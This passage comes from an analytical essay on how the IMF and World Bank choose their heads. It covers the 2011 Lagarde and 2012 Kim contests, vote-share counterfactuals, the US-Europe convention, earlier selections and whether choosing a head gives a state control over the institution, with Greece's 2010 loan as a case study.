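| EU countries | more than 30 | 27.99 |
| Japan | 9.4 | 9.60 |
| Total | more than 55.8 | 53.64 |

The American figure of 16.38% was out of date. Guebert (2008), in *G20 International Financial Institutions Governance*, gave the same percentage four years earlier, when the United States had 265,219 votes. It still had that number in June 2011, but its percentage had fallen because other members had bought shares. Japan was one of them, and its vote share rose from 7.86% to 9.60%. The EU figure of more than 30% probably includes other countries whose votes European directors cast.

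The next table, in the World Bank's 2012 annual report, *2012年度报告* (2012), shows the United States with 15.63% of the votes. That share was calculated with a new formula for basic votes, which took effect on 27 June 2012, ten weeks after the board selected Kim. Under the old formula, the United States would still have had about 16.1% in June 2012, so the 2011 table is a good guide to voting shares during the contest.

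The United States and the EU countries had 44.0% of the Bank's votes, so CNNMoney's estimate of "roughly 50%" for the United States and Europe was somewhat high. With Japan, they had 53.6%, enough to elect a President without any other country's votes. At the Fund in 2011, the United States and the EU countries had been closer to half without Japan, with 47.8%.

Block voting could have taken some European votes away from the group, as Spain's support for Carstens had shown. But the group would have had 50.9% even without Spain, Ireland and Poland, three EU countries that sat in mixed constituencies at the Fund.

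Developing countries could not have outvoted this group even if they had all agreed, so Okonjo-Iweala needed at least one rich country to vote for her. A reform adopted in 2010 was meant to raise the vote share of developing and transition countries (those moving from central planning to a market economy) to 47.19%, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Analysis of World Bank voting reforms* (2010).

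If every member outside the United States, the EU and Japan had supported Okonjo-Iweala, she would have had 46.4% of the votes. The support of any one of Germany, France or the United Kingdom would then have given her a majority, because each had more than 4%. But Canada supported Kim, so she would have needed two of those three. Without China and India as well, she would have needed all three.

### Who backed whom

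The Bank did not publish a vote count or a list of each candidate's supporters. Most of what outsiders know comes from the Reuters report on the selection, and some of the reported positions come from unnamed sources.

| Members | Vote share (%) | Position | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 16.05 | Kim | Obama's nomination |
| Western Europe | about 25 | Kim | Press reports |
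| Japan | 9.60 | Kim | Press reports |
| Canada | 2.73 | Kim | Press reports |
| China and India | 5.45 | Kim | Three unnamed sources cited by Reuters |
| Russia and Mexico | 3.88 | Probably Kim | Weak; Reuters did not name them |
| South Africa | 0.83 | Okonjo-Iweala | Nominated her |
| Brazil | 2.03 | Okonjo-Iweala | Press reports, after it had nominated Ocampo |

The figure for Western Europe covers the fifteen countries that joined the EU before 2004. Those countries, the United States and Japan together held 50.7% of the votes, so Kim had a majority even without the EU's newer members.

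Among Okonjo-Iweala's supporters, South Africa's position is the best documented because it nominated her publicly. Nigeria and Angola, which shared a director with South Africa, also backed her, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Africa and World Bank Presidency*. Inter Press Service reported that the African Union supported her. African members held about 7% of the votes, so even with all of them and Brazil she would have had only about 9%, slightly less than Carstens's declared supporters had at the Fund.

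The reports about China and India matter most for explaining why the emerging countries did not unite. Reuters attributed them to three unnamed sources and did not give the two governments' reasons. The International Business Times added that the emerging countries had split "at the last minute", but it relied on Reuters for the two countries' positions, so it does not independently confirm them. Ocampo's withdrawal left the developing countries with a single candidate, and if the reports are right, the two most populous of them still chose the American.

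Russia's and Mexico's support for Kim is less certain. Both countries often appear in lists of his supporters, but Reuters mentioned only "some emerging economies" besides China and India. Kim had a majority without Russia or Mexico.

The board's announcement confirms that the directors disagreed. It said the final nominees "received support from different member countries", so at least one country had supported someone other than Kim, most likely Okonjo-Iweala, since Ocampo had already withdrawn. In March the board had expected to choose the President "by consensus", but its April announcement described Kim only as "selected". The Fund had used the word "consensus" for Lagarde's selection, despite public support for Carstens.

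Reuters described the decision as "not unanimous". This could describe either a formal vote or a straw poll after which Okonjo-Iweala's supporters let the decision go through. The announcement's wording does not show which happened or how large the minority was. Kim thanked the member countries for their "broad support" in the World Bank's *Statement from Dr. Jim Yong Kim regarding his selection* (2012). Obama called the process "open and transparent" in *Statement on the Selection of Jim Yong Kim as President* (2012), although the public could not see how any director had voted.

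### Did Europe repay American support for Lagarde?

A common explanation for Europe's support for Kim is that European governments were returning a favour. The United States had endorsed Lagarde in June 2011 and needed European votes the following April.

Inter Press Service made a careful version of this argument, reporting that the challengers' only hope was to split the European vote and that observers thought this highly unlikely because Washington had given Lagarde critical support. In *A Stranglehold on the Bank*, a column for Dartmouth's student newspaper, Yang (2012) went further, writing that the United States had asked Europe to return a favour and that this had secured the job for Kim. Yang offered no evidence of such a request. The Conversation relayed a similar claim from *The Nation*, a Nigerian newspaper, that Washington had secured the EU's support by backing Lagarde.

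One official statement also suggests that the two selections were linked. According to Inter Press Service, the Development Committee acknowledged a "historic parallelism" between the Bank's selection process and the Fund's in a communiqué issued after Lagarde's selection. In the same communiqué, the committee promised that the Bank's process would be open and merit-based. Ministers were evidently aware that each choice affected the other, but that awareness falls well short of an agreement to exchange votes.

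European votes were worth seeking. If the EU countries had abstained, a candidate would have needed 36.0% of all votes for a majority of those cast. The United States, Japan and Canada had 28.4% between them, and China and India would have raised this to 33.8%. Kim would still have needed other supporters, such as Russia and Mexico, to win against a united opposition. Lagarde could have won even if the United States had abstained, so Europe had depended less on American votes than Kim did on European ones.

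Canada's and Japan's support for Kim counts against the idea that his backing was mainly repayment. Canada had endorsed Carstens in 2011 and Japan had not declared a preference, so neither had any obvious debt to Washington over Lagarde. Their reason for supporting Kim, perhaps a wish to stay on good terms with the Bank's largest shareholder, could have persuaded European governments too.

Congressional funding may also have been a consideration. Nancy Alexander of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, argued that Obama had to propose an American if he wanted Congress to fund the Bank. European governments that wanted the Bank to be well funded could have accepted an American as its president for the same reason.

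Some of them may also have liked Kim's plans. In September 2012, Germany's director at the Bank, Ingrid Hoven, wrote in the World Bank's *Jahresbericht der deutschen Exekutivdirektorin bei der Weltbank* (2012) that he looked set to speed up the reforms that shareholders had ordered in 2010. But Kim had taken office by then, and a director has good reason to be polite about a new President.

The convention explains European support for Kim more simply than a special favour does. European governments had accepted American Presidents of the Bank for more than sixty years before Lagarde's selection, and they still wanted to keep the top job at the Fund. If they had helped to defeat Kim, the United States would have had little reason to support another European there. Stuenkel (2012), in *Does Kim Signal World Bank Changes*, observed that Okonjo-Iweala never came close to weakening rich countries'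 support for Kim, as we would expect if European governments were thinking about the next vacancy at the Fund, whether or not Washington pressed them to return its support for Lagarde.

American support for Lagarde could still have mattered indirectly. By endorsing her, the United States showed that it was keeping to the convention even when emerging countries had a serious candidate. If it had backed Carstens instead, European governments would have had much less to lose by voting for Okonjo-Iweala.

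## Whether vote shares or tradition decided the outcomes

Lagarde in 2011 and Kim in 2012 each had the support of countries with more than half of the votes. Each also had the nationality that convention called for, and emerging countries had not agreed on a rival to either. Any of these facts could explain why they won. One way to separate them is to hypothetically change one at a time and recount the votes. The Fund's other selections, from 1973 onwards, help to check the answer.

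### Three possible explanations

If vote shares decided the outcomes, Lagarde and Kim won because the largest shareholders preferred them. The same governments with different vote shares might have chosen someone else, and we would expect the nationality of the heads to change as votes moved towards emerging countries.

If the convention decided the outcomes, governments backed Lagarde largely because she was European and Kim largely because he was American. We would then expect governments to choose doubtful candidates of the customary nationality over good ones from elsewhere, and modest changes in vote shares to make little difference.

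If the challengers lost because they failed to unite, a single candidate backed by every emerging country could have won, and developing countries should have done better in earlier selections when they agreed with each other.

Vote shares can't fully explain the outcomes. The United States has far more votes than any other country, yet no American has ever headed the Fund except in an acting role. Jikon Lai similarly argued in a 2019 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that on financial interest alone the United States would have a better claim to the post than Europe.

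The United States gave up that claim at the start. In a March 1946 letter cited in an official IMF history, the economist John Maynard Keynes reported that he and Vinson agreed that Harry Dexter White, a senior US Treasury official, would have been "ideally suited" to run the Fund. But the Americans had already decided to prioritize the presidency of the Bank. The other major members at the time were mostly European, so they could name a European to run the Fund.

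### The same vote shares without the convention

Suppose vote shares in 2011 had been the same but the United States had felt no obligation to support a European. In the best case for Carstens, it would have voted for him. China and Russia might have changed sides too, because they endorsed Lagarde only when she was almost certain to win. The table shows how these changes would have affected the count of declared supporters.

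| Countries that switch to Carstens | Lagarde (%) | Carstens (%) | Undeclared (%) | Part of the undeclared vote Lagarde would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.5 | 9.7 | 29.8 | None |
| United States | 43.7 | 26.5 | 29.8 | About a fifth |
| United States, China and Russia | 37.5 | 32.7 | 29.8 | About two fifths |

Lagarde would have stayed ahead even in the last row, because she had nearly all of the EU's votes. But the convention may have helped unite the EU, since governments have more reason to agree on a candidate they expect to win.

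EU governments also try to agree on candidates for international posts that no such convention covers, according to *The Process for Selecting and Appointing the Managing Director* (Peretz 2008), a background paper for the Fund's evaluators. But when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, needed a new Secretary-General in 2006, EU governments agreed not to take a common position, and two candidates came from EU countries. Peretz considered this an important factor in the final decision. If the EU had done the same at the Fund in 2011, Lagarde's lead would have been much less secure.

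At the Bank, dropping the convention would have freed European governments to vote against the American candidate, Kim. If all of them had supported Okonjo-Iweala, along with Brazil and the African members, she would have had about 37% of the votes. Kim would have had 33.8% from the United States, Japan, Canada, China and India, and would have needed more than half of the remaining 29% to win.

Even if the EU's votes had split evenly between the two candidates, Kim would have had 47.8% and would almost certainly have won. Okonjo-Iweala therefore needed most of the EU's votes.

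### One country, one vote

Suppose the convention had stayed but each member had had one vote. Both institutions had 187 members at the time of these contests, so a majority would have been 94 votes if every member had voted. The United States and the EU countries, which together held nearly half of the Fund's votes, would have had 28, or 15%.

The table counts countries instead of vote shares, based on positions that governments declared or the press reported. It counts Spain as supporting Lagarde because Spain preferred her and was committed to Carstens only by an agreement with its constituency. Kim's total includes Russia, Mexico and the EU's newer members, though their support is less well documented. Okonjo-Iweala's total is based on the assumption that African governments would have followed the African Union.

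| Contest | Winner's supporters | Challenger's supporters | Position unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund, 2011 | Lagarde, 47 | Carstens, 16 | 124 |
| Bank, 2012 | Kim, 34 | Okonjo-Iweala, a little over 50 | About 100 |

Lagarde may still have won. She would have needed 47 of the 124 undeclared countries, or 38%, while Carstens would have needed 78. Outside the United States and the EU, the two parties to the convention, 19 countries had declared for her and 16 for Carstens.

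But governments declared their support for Lagarde under weighted voting, when she was the clear favourite, and some may only have wanted to be on the winning side. Most African members had not declared, and if they had agreed on Carstens, the race would have been open.

Okonjo-Iweala's position in 2012 looks more like Lagarde's than Carstens's, because she would have started ahead of Kim and needed a little over 40 of the roughly 100 remaining countries. But this count is much less reliable than the one for 2011, because nearly all of her total depends on the African Union's endorsement, which did not bind its members. Nobody knows how most small countries in Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific would have voted.

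Equal votes would therefore probably have left a European at the head of the Fund but might well have ended the run of American presidents at the Bank. One reason for the difference is that Europe has many states and the United States is only one, so under equal voting an American candidate would depend almost entirely on other countries' support.

### If the emerging economies had united

The challengers would have come closer with united support, but they still would not have had enough votes to win. At the Fund, the BRICS countries and Carstens's declared supporters together had 20.7% of the votes. At the Bank, Okonjo-Iweala would have had about 18% if China, India, Russia and Mexico had backed her as well as Brazil and all the African members.

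Even a much broader alliance would have had too few votes. In 2004 the directors for developing countries at the Fund had a voting group, the G-11, that represented more than 100 countries and held about 30% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was enough to block decisions that needed an 85% majority, such as a change in quotas, but far too little to choose a head by simple majority or to stop others from choosing one.

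To win in 2011 against the United States and a united EU, Carstens would have needed practically every other country. Those countries had 52.2% of the votes, so losing Russia alone would have left him short of half. They also included rich countries such as Japan, Norway and Switzerland, which had little reason to join a campaign by emerging economies. At the Bank, all the countries outside the United States, the EU and Japan together had only 46.4% of the votes.

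These calculations assume that rich countries would have voted the same way whatever the others did. But a government might be reluctant to impose a head on a hundred countries that had agreed on someone else.

### What developing countries won in 1973 and 1987

Such reluctance may have decided the Fund's selection in 1973. Peretz recounts that the industrial countries, including the United States, had agreed to propose Emile van Lennep, the Secretary-General of the OECD. They almost certainly had enough votes to elect him. But developing countries disliked the choice and persuaded the Netherlands to propose Johannes Witteveen, a former Dutch finance minister, whom everyone accepted.

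Vote shares don't explain this result well, because the countries with most of the votes gave up their own candidate. The convention still survived. According to a commentary in The Moscow Times (2011), Roberto Alemann, a former Argentine economics minister, had substantial support that year. Developing countries got one Dutch candidate replaced with another, but Alemann was not chosen.

When the post next became vacant, in 1978, European governments made no effort to agree on one candidate, and the United States was the first to approach Jacques de Larosière, the director of the French Treasury. Willem Duisenberg, another former Dutch finance minister, became a serious rival. This time the developing countries were divided, and Duisenberg withdrew when the five largest industrial economies all backed de Larosière.

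The 1973 and 1978 selections are the best evidence that unity among developing countries matters, but in both years it could affect only which European was chosen.

The contest to succeed de Larosière, which the board settled in December 1986, is harder to interpret. A narrow majority of EU governments backed Onno Ruding, the Dutch finance minister, but Michel Camdessus of France refused to withdraw. The United States and others abstained from the straw polls, and developing countries gave Camdessus the victory.

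The United States had a preference in this contest, although it appeared to stand aside and let others decide. The IMF history reports that American officials quietly let it be known that they were displeased with Ruding, who had opposed their economic policies. Peretz reports that James Baker, the US Treasury Secretary, preferred Camdessus. The developing countries had the decisive votes, but they used them for the candidate whom the United States also wanted. We can't tell from this contest whether they could have elected someone Washington opposed.

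### The American objection in 2000

When Camdessus announced his resignation, Germany proposed its deputy finance minister, Caio Koch-Weser. EU governments took until the end of February 2000 to endorse him. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2000), they agreed on a candidate only after African governments and Japan had pressed them into it by nominating their own. Japan nominated Eisuke Sakakibara, its former deputy finance minister. African and other developing countries backed Stanley Fischer, the Fund's American second-in-command. The Fund ruled Fischer out when he tried again in 2011.

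Euromoney's *Unnatural selection* reports that in the board's straw poll in early March, Koch-Weser received 43%, Fischer 12% and Sakakibara 9%. The other 36% went to none of them, presumably because directors abstained. President Clinton told the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, that the United States would not accept Koch-Weser but very much wanted Germany to name the next candidate. Germany proposed Horst Köhler, and the board selected him on 23 March.

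Abstentions don't count in a formal vote, and Koch-Weser's 43% in the straw poll was about two thirds of the 64% that went to a candidate. He would therefore have been elected if the same directors had abstained again. Some of them might have voted against him instead, and the United States probably would have. But he withdrew without a formal vote, so the American objection had more effect than the votes of those who shared it could have had alone.

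The same episode is strong evidence that the convention influenced the choice. Clinton's administration could have used its votes for Fischer, an American citizen whom Camdessus supported and developing countries had nominated. Instead it refused to back him and asked for another German.

Within the EU, too, nationality mattered more than suitability. Peretz describes a feeling that it was Germany's "turn" for a major international post, because Britain, Italy and France had recently had theirs or would soon. According to a 2004 Project Syndicate commentary, the rule was therefore that a German acceptable to America would get the job.

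European governments had a similar chance to object in 2005, when President George W. Bush nominated Paul Wolfowitz to head the World Bank. French and German leaders had objections but decided not to fight the nomination, according to Weiss. Each side has sometimes disliked the other's candidate, but neither has tried to take the other's post.

### A united Europe in 2004 and 2007

Köhler left in March 2004. The EU considered Rodrigo de Rato of Spain and Jean Lemierre of France, and settled on de Rato on 22 April. By then, a director for developing countries had proposed three non-Europeans, one of whom remained a candidate until the final meeting. After a straw poll, the board appointed de Rato by consensus on 4 May.

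Before the selection, the G-11 directors joined those for Russia, Australia and Switzerland in calling for several candidates from different regions. Twelve days later the G-11 conceded that the nationality rule was unlikely to end for the moment, and asked for smaller changes, such as a meeting between the candidates and the board. Developing countries largely agreed on the principle, but a united Europe, supported by the other large industrial countries, still prevailed. Peretz judged that the outcome was never in doubt.

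Strauss-Kahn's only rival in 2007 was also a European. Russia nominated Josef Tošovský, a former Czech prime minister and central bank governor, although a candidate's own government customarily did this. The German director nominated Strauss-Kahn on behalf of the whole EU, including the Czech Republic. Before he knew the final list of candidates, the US Treasury Secretary had said that he would support any European of "real stature", which is hard to explain by vote shares alone.

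Unlike in 1987, the EU now agreed on one candidate in advance. Peretz noted that until 2000 other members had usually had some choice between Europeans. Once the EU presented a single name, they could either accept that person or challenge the convention.

### Promises to choose on merit

Governments promised several times to open up the selection. The working groups that the Fund and the Bank set up in 2000 produced the most detailed plan. They proposed that an advisory group of eminent people, helped by a recruitment firm, should assess all the candidates before the directors drew up a shortlist. Candidates would not need a government's nomination, though their own government should at least not object to them. No head could serve more than two terms.

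The directors did not use the plan in 2004, saying they had to decide quickly. That reason did not apply in 2007, when de Rato gave months of notice. The board then adopted a timetable, a profile of the ideal candidate, and interviews, which were the parts that required the large shareholders to give up the least. Peretz thought European countries and the United States probably avoided the rest because they wanted to keep the convention.

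In October 2007, just after Strauss-Kahn's selection, EU ministers said they were willing to discuss how the Fund chose its head, but only as part of a broader reform covering the top jobs at other financial institutions. The United States made no similar offer about the Bank. If each side will give up its post only when the other does, both can keep their posts.

More promises followed the financial crisis. The Congressional Research Service reports that the G20 leaders called for merit-based selection in 2009 but left the matter out of the communiqués of their summits in Toronto and Seoul. A committee under Trevor Manuel, then South Africa's finance minister, also called such a process "essential" in 2009. The Fund made its own commitment that year, but the Bretton Woods Project's *Heading for the right choice?* (2011) found that the Fund had since said nothing in public about the subject,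 though it had appointed two new deputy managing directors.

The 2011 procedure was an improvement, and the IMF used it again in later rounds. In 2016 the board again promised a selection "without geographical preferences", and Lagarde was the only nominee. A commentary in Diplomatic Courier argued that the merit-based process had served only as a quality check on Europe's choice.

This criticism is harsh but mostly fair. The new rules regulated how the directors examined candidates, but not how governments decided whom to support, which they usually did before the examination began. Peretz had seen the same problem at the OECD, where candidates sent their CVs, toured the capitals and sat for interviews over several months, but few ambassadors changed their minds.

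### One candidate at a time since 2012

Since the contests of 2011 and 2012, every selection for the two posts has had a single nominee: Lagarde and Kim for second terms in 2016, David Malpass and Kristalina Georgieva in 2019, Ajay Banga in 2023, and Georgieva again in 2024.

Three of these six were sitting heads who wanted to stay. Their cases provide less evidence about the convention than the others because governments rarely challenge an incumbent they can work with. There was talk of other candidates before Camdessus won a third term in 1996, but none came forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IMF Names Camdessus Director for 3rd Term*.

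The two vacancies of 2019 are more informative. Kim resigned in January, and in April the board replaced him with Malpass, a US Treasury official who had criticised the Bank. Lagarde resigned in July. According to the RSIS commentary, observers expected another European to lead the Fund because the United States had just had an "easy pass" with Malpass. The French finance minister answered "No" when a journalist asked whether a non-European could get the job.

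Europe had no obvious candidate. Weiss reported that one European finance minister privately told CNBC that no "tried and tested European all-rounder" was available. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, had the right experience, but he was Canadian as well as British and Irish, and some considered him not European enough. The EU chose Georgieva, who had no background in monetary policy and was over the Fund's age limit. The Fund's governors then changed the by-laws to abolish the limit. We would expect both the passing over of Carney and the rule change if nationality came first, although many members may have thought an age limit outdated anyway.

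Other candidates were available. Good Authority's *The International Monetary Fund will select a new director* (2019) reported that Mexico's president was ready to back Carstens again, that Ocampo was a possible contender, and that Britain was promoting its former finance minister George Osborne. But no government nominated any of them, and Georgieva took the job unopposed on 1 October.

EU finance ministers endorsed Georgieva in early March 2024, before the IMF board opened nominations on 14 March. The Bretton Woods Project's *Undemocratic gentleman’s agreement will further challenge next IMF managing director* (2024) concluded that the process was closed to other candidates before it began. allAfrica's *IMF Executive Board Initiates Selection Process for the Next Managing Director* quotes the board describing its process as "open, merit-based, and transparent".

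Neither post has fallen vacant since. Georgieva was still Managing Director in September 2026, when the IMF (2026) announced a senior appointment she had made. Banga (2026) addressed the annual meetings in Bangkok that October as World Bank Group President.

The United States and the EU, which the convention favors, together held a smaller share of the Fund's votes in 2024 than the 47.8% they held in 2011, yet nobody stood against their candidate. Britain, with about 4% of the votes, had left the EU in 2020, and China's share had risen from 3.82% in 2011 to 6.08%, mostly because of the quota reform that took effect in 2016.

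This is a weaker objection to the view that vote shares decide than it first appears. Oscar Ugarteche, a Mexico-based economist, strengthened it in the Bretton Woods Project's *Tout change et rien change pas*, which observed that countries outside the G7 group of large rich economies already had more than half of the Fund's quotas in 2019, enough on paper to elect someone else. But those countries include Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Poland and the other smaller EU members, which supported Georgieva, and the rest had no majority without them.

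### How votes can matter when nobody votes

An uncontested race doesn't show that vote shares are irrelevant, because governments can count votes before they nominate anyone. Suppose a government would gain B if its candidate won and lose C if the candidate were defeated, and that p is the chance of winning. Nominating someone is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C).

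If, for illustration, winning would benefit a government nine times as much as losing would harm it, the government needs at least a 10% chance of winning to justify putting forward a candidate. If it loses, it might annoy the United States or several European countries, and its candidate, often a serving minister or central banker, would be defeated in public. Its chance may well be under 10% against a group that starts with close to half of the votes and has already agreed on a candidate.

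Each government that stays out of the contest also makes the next one less likely to enter. Members who would have preferred someone else have no other candidate to support, so they endorse the favourite or keep quiet. The convention then looks more popular than it is, and later challengers expect even less support. The EU can strengthen this effect by announcing its choice early, as it did in 2007 and 2024.

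This would explain why China's larger share changed so little. The increase added 2.26 percentage points to the votes a challenger might hope for. If the chance of winning was still too low to make a challenge worthwhile, there would still be only one candidate. A larger shift could then suddenly lead several governments to nominate candidates in the same year.

Carstens and Okonjo-Iweala stood anyway, which suggests that a losing campaign can be worthwhile. Carstens's challenge gave Lagarde a reason to visit Beijing, Brasília and Delhi and promise reforms. But each challenger's declared supporters held less than 10% of the votes, which probably influenced other governments.

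Another possible reason for the uncontested races is that most governments were content with the candidates. Georgieva was the first head of the Fund from eastern Europe and had been second-in-command at the Bank. Banga grew up and began his career in India. This explanation is less convincing for Malpass, given his views on the Bank. It also fits poorly with a 2018 evaluation of the Fund's governance, cited by Good Authority, in which many member states considered the selection "too limited by nationality considerations". Governments that hold this view and still nominate nobody are more likely to be discouraged than satisfied.

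### Which explanation fits 2011 and 2012

Lagarde could probably have won with either the convention or weighted votes alone. If the United States, China and Russia had all switched to Carstens, she would have needed about two fifths of the undeclared votes. With one vote per country, she would have needed about two fifths of the undeclared countries. In both cases her advantage came from a united EU. The convention better explains why the EU and the United States both backed her, and vote shares explain why so few other governments thought the convention worth resisting.

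Kim's victory depended more on weighted voting and the convention together than on either alone. He might have lost if Europe had turned against him or if every country had had one vote. The United States had 16% of the Bank's votes, so it needed the convention to bring in Europe's 28%, and it needed weighted voting for those two shares to count for more than some fifty African votes.

The challengers' failure to unite did not decide either contest, because even a united group of emerging countries would have needed support from rich ones. It might have won some, but the 1973 selection suggests that it would more likely have blocked a candidate than installed its own. That year, united developing countries made the industrial countries withdraw a candidate, but the replacement was still a European.

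## When choosing the head gives control of the institution

The United States and European governments have kept the top jobs at the Bank and the Fund for eighty years. This would matter much less if the heads took no instructions from those governments once in office, as both treaties require. But in 2011 Carstens warned that a European head of the Fund would have a conflict of interest during the euro crisis. A chief inspector chosen by the leading AI powers would raise the same worry.

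### Four kinds of power

A member state can have four kinds of power that are easy to confuse:

- **Picking:** getting a particular person selected as head.
- **Vetoing:** keeping a particular person out, as the United States did with Koch-Weser in 2000.
- **Threatening:** making a head fear dismissal or the loss of another term.
- **Steering:** getting the institution to make a particular decision.

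Capture is a state's ability to make an institution act in that state's interest against the institution's mandate. Only steering can amount to capture. A government that persuades the Fund to make a loan its rules allow has influenced the Fund but not captured it.

To show capture, we would need evidence that a state wanted a particular decision, that the mandate or the rules called for a different one, and that the institution would have decided differently without that state's influence. To attribute the capture to how the head was chosen, we would also need reason to think that another head would have acted differently, which is the hardest condition to meet.

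The argument that choosing the head leads to capture has four premises:

1. A state, or a group of states, can decide who becomes head or how long the head stays.
2. As a result, the head shares those states' aims or is afraid to cross them.
3. The head has enough power inside the institution to change its decisions.
4. The head uses that power to favour those states where the mandate requires something else.

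The contests of 2011 and 2012 support the first premise for the United States and Europe together, though neither had a majority alone. That makes the second premise less certain, because Lagarde had the backing of 27 EU governments and the United States, and a head cannot please all 28 when they disagree.

Still, governments have ways to get a head who suits them. Copelovitch and Rickard (2021), in *Partisan Technocrats*, suggest that governments can use a candidate's political past to predict how the candidate would act in office. A head who acts differently may lose the chance of a second term.

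### Heads who lost their jobs, and one who kept hers

Pierre-Paul Schweitzer, a Frenchman, became head of the Fund in 1963 with American support. By 1971 he was publicly at odds with Washington over the dollar. The contents list of the Senate Finance Committee's *International Aspects of the President's New Economic Policies* includes an article headed "IMF Managing Director Insists that U.S. Must Devalue Dollar". According to Peretz, the US Treasury Secretary later lobbied successfully against a third term for him. This is usually explained by the quarrel over the dollar, though the sequence of events alone doesn't prove it.

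The United States ended Schweitzer's career at the Fund but gained little control over the institution. It had already devalued the dollar in December 1971, so his departure in 1973 came too late to affect that dispute. It also failed to get van Lennep, the successor it had agreed to propose, because developing countries objected.

Schweitzer's fate may have made later heads more careful. That effect would be very hard to detect, because a head who avoids a quarrel with the US Treasury leaves no record of one.

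Paul Wolfowitz's departure from the World Bank in 2007 shows the limits of choosing an institution's head as a way to control it. President Bush had nominated Wolfowitz, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, to lead the Bank. In May 2007 a committee of the Bank's directors concluded that he had broken its rules by arranging a promotion and a large pay rise for his partner, Shaha Riza, a Bank employee who was moving to the US State Department. European governments pressed for him to go. The Bush administration defended him until almost the end, but he announced his resignation on 17 May.

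The United States put Wolfowitz in office but could not keep him there once enough other members wanted him out. The post still went to another American, because Bush nominated Robert Zoellick and nobody stood against him. The inquiry concerned Wolfowitz's personal conduct, so it is little evidence of whether he had steered the Bank's lending towards American interests.

Kristalina Georgieva survived a similar crisis at the Fund in 2021, over her conduct in her previous job as chief executive of the World Bank under Kim. The Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of countries by how easy they made it to run a company. That September, the Bank released an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that Georgieva and aides in Kim's office had pressured staff over China's position in the ranking published in 2017. Staff changed the data, and China came 78th instead of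 85th. Georgieva denied any wrongdoing.

Member states disagreed about whether she should stay at the Fund. France and other European governments supported her, and African finance ministers defended her publicly. The United States and Japan were much more hesitant. On 11 October the Fund's board said that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and expressed its confidence in her. The United States and Japan together had less than a quarter of the votes, and dismissing her would have needed a majority of the votes cast.

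The alleged conduct is more relevant to capture than the fight over her job. If WilmerHale was right, the Bank altered a supposedly technical finding in favour of China, which had less than 5% of its votes and had not chosen its American President. The Bank was asking its members for more capital at the time and needed China's agreement. A state can apparently get favourable treatment from an institution without any control over who heads it, if the institution wants that state's money badly enough.

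### Greece and the two sentences

The Fund's loan to Greece in May 2010 is a better test of steering. At the time, a country could normally borrow up to 600% of its quota over the life of a programme. To lend more, the Fund applied four criteria, one of which required a "high probability" that the country could sustain its public debt. Many of the Fund's senior staff did not believe Greece met this criterion.

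One solution was to restructure the debt, which would have imposed losses on the banks and other investors who had lent to Greece. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and some euro-area governments firmly opposed this, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Two Key IMF Decisions*. They had decided against it among themselves before they invited the Fund to help in late March. Strauss-Kahn, then the Managing Director, went along with their decision.

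On 9 May the board approved a loan of €30 billion, more than 3,200% of Greece's quota. The same vote changed the criterion so that the Fund could lend such sums despite serious doubts about a country's debt if there was "a high risk of international systemic spillovers", meaning that the crisis might spread abroad. The Fund used the exemption again for Ireland and Portugal, and the board removed it in January 2016.

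The directors barely knew that they were changing a rule. The change consisted of two sentences inside the staff report on Greece, and few directors grasped what they meant until one of them raised the subject at the meeting. De Las Casas (2016), in *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis*, a background paper for the Fund's evaluators, reconstructed how this happened:

| Date in 2010 | Event |
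| --- | --- |
| 16 April | The board discusses a short staff note which suggests that Greece could meet all four criteria |
| Late April | Management is already considering ways to change the criterion |
| 2 May | Directors learn the size of the loan, just before the public announcement |
| 5–6 May | Directors receive the full documents, including the rule change |
| 9 May | The board approves the loan and the change together |

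Several directors had asked repeatedly how much the Fund would lend, and management had not told them. Some found the newspapers more informative than the Fund's staff, and at least one director described the board's role as a "theatrical exercise". The board could legally have rejected the loan on 9 May, but that would have meant overruling management during a financial panic, after European governments had publicly committed themselves.

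This may have been capture. European authorities had an interest in avoiding losses for their banks and a wider panic, and the loan did not meet the Fund's criteria as they stood. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded that lending to a country with such doubtful debt undermined the purpose of the criteria, which was to make the Fund less vulnerable to pressure.

But the Office also found that the rule change was an internal matter and the Europeans had not asked for it. Senior staff disagreed about Greece's debt, and the new wording allowed the doubters to support the loan without pretending it met the old test. The Fund's lawyers advised that an exception for Greece alone would breach the principle of treating members equally, so the exemption had to cover all similar cases.

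Many officials also had a sincere reason to avoid a restructuring. They feared that losses on Greek debt would set off another panic, less than two years after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank. The Office reports that members with a majority of the votes preferred to wait. Experts it consulted still disagreed years later about whether the decision had been right.

It is even less clear that a head from outside Europe would have decided differently. The directors whom de Las Casas interviewed thought the process should have been more open, but they also thought openness would have had little or no effect on the final decisions. European governments had put Strauss-Kahn, a European, in office, yet he disagreed with some of them and lost. According to an insider account cited by Copelovitch and Rickard, he argued in private against French and German officials who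 opposed debt relief. He also wanted bondholders of Irish banks to take losses, but European governments and the United States opposed this.

European governments therefore seem to have steered the Fund on Greece, but mostly through decisions they had already made in Brussels and their weight on the board. Choosing the Fund's head probably made this easier. Strauss-Kahn dealt directly with European finance ministers and called at least two meetings of European directors to report on the negotiations. Members outside Europe had good reason to feel left out.

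Lagarde inherited these programmes in July 2011. In Diplomatic Courier, Ngaire Woods, an Oxford scholar of international institutions, links Europe's special treatment to its hold on the post. She cites the historian Harold James, who found that Strauss-Kahn and especially Lagarde spent far more time on the European programmes than earlier heads had spent on the largest ones in Latin America or Asia. Unlike her predecessors, Lagarde also regularly attended meetings of the EU's finance ministers. James allows that the Fund was adapting to new circumstances, and the sums alone would have justified a lot of attention. Greece, Ireland and Portugal received nearly 80% of the Fund's lending in its financial years 2011–14, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office.

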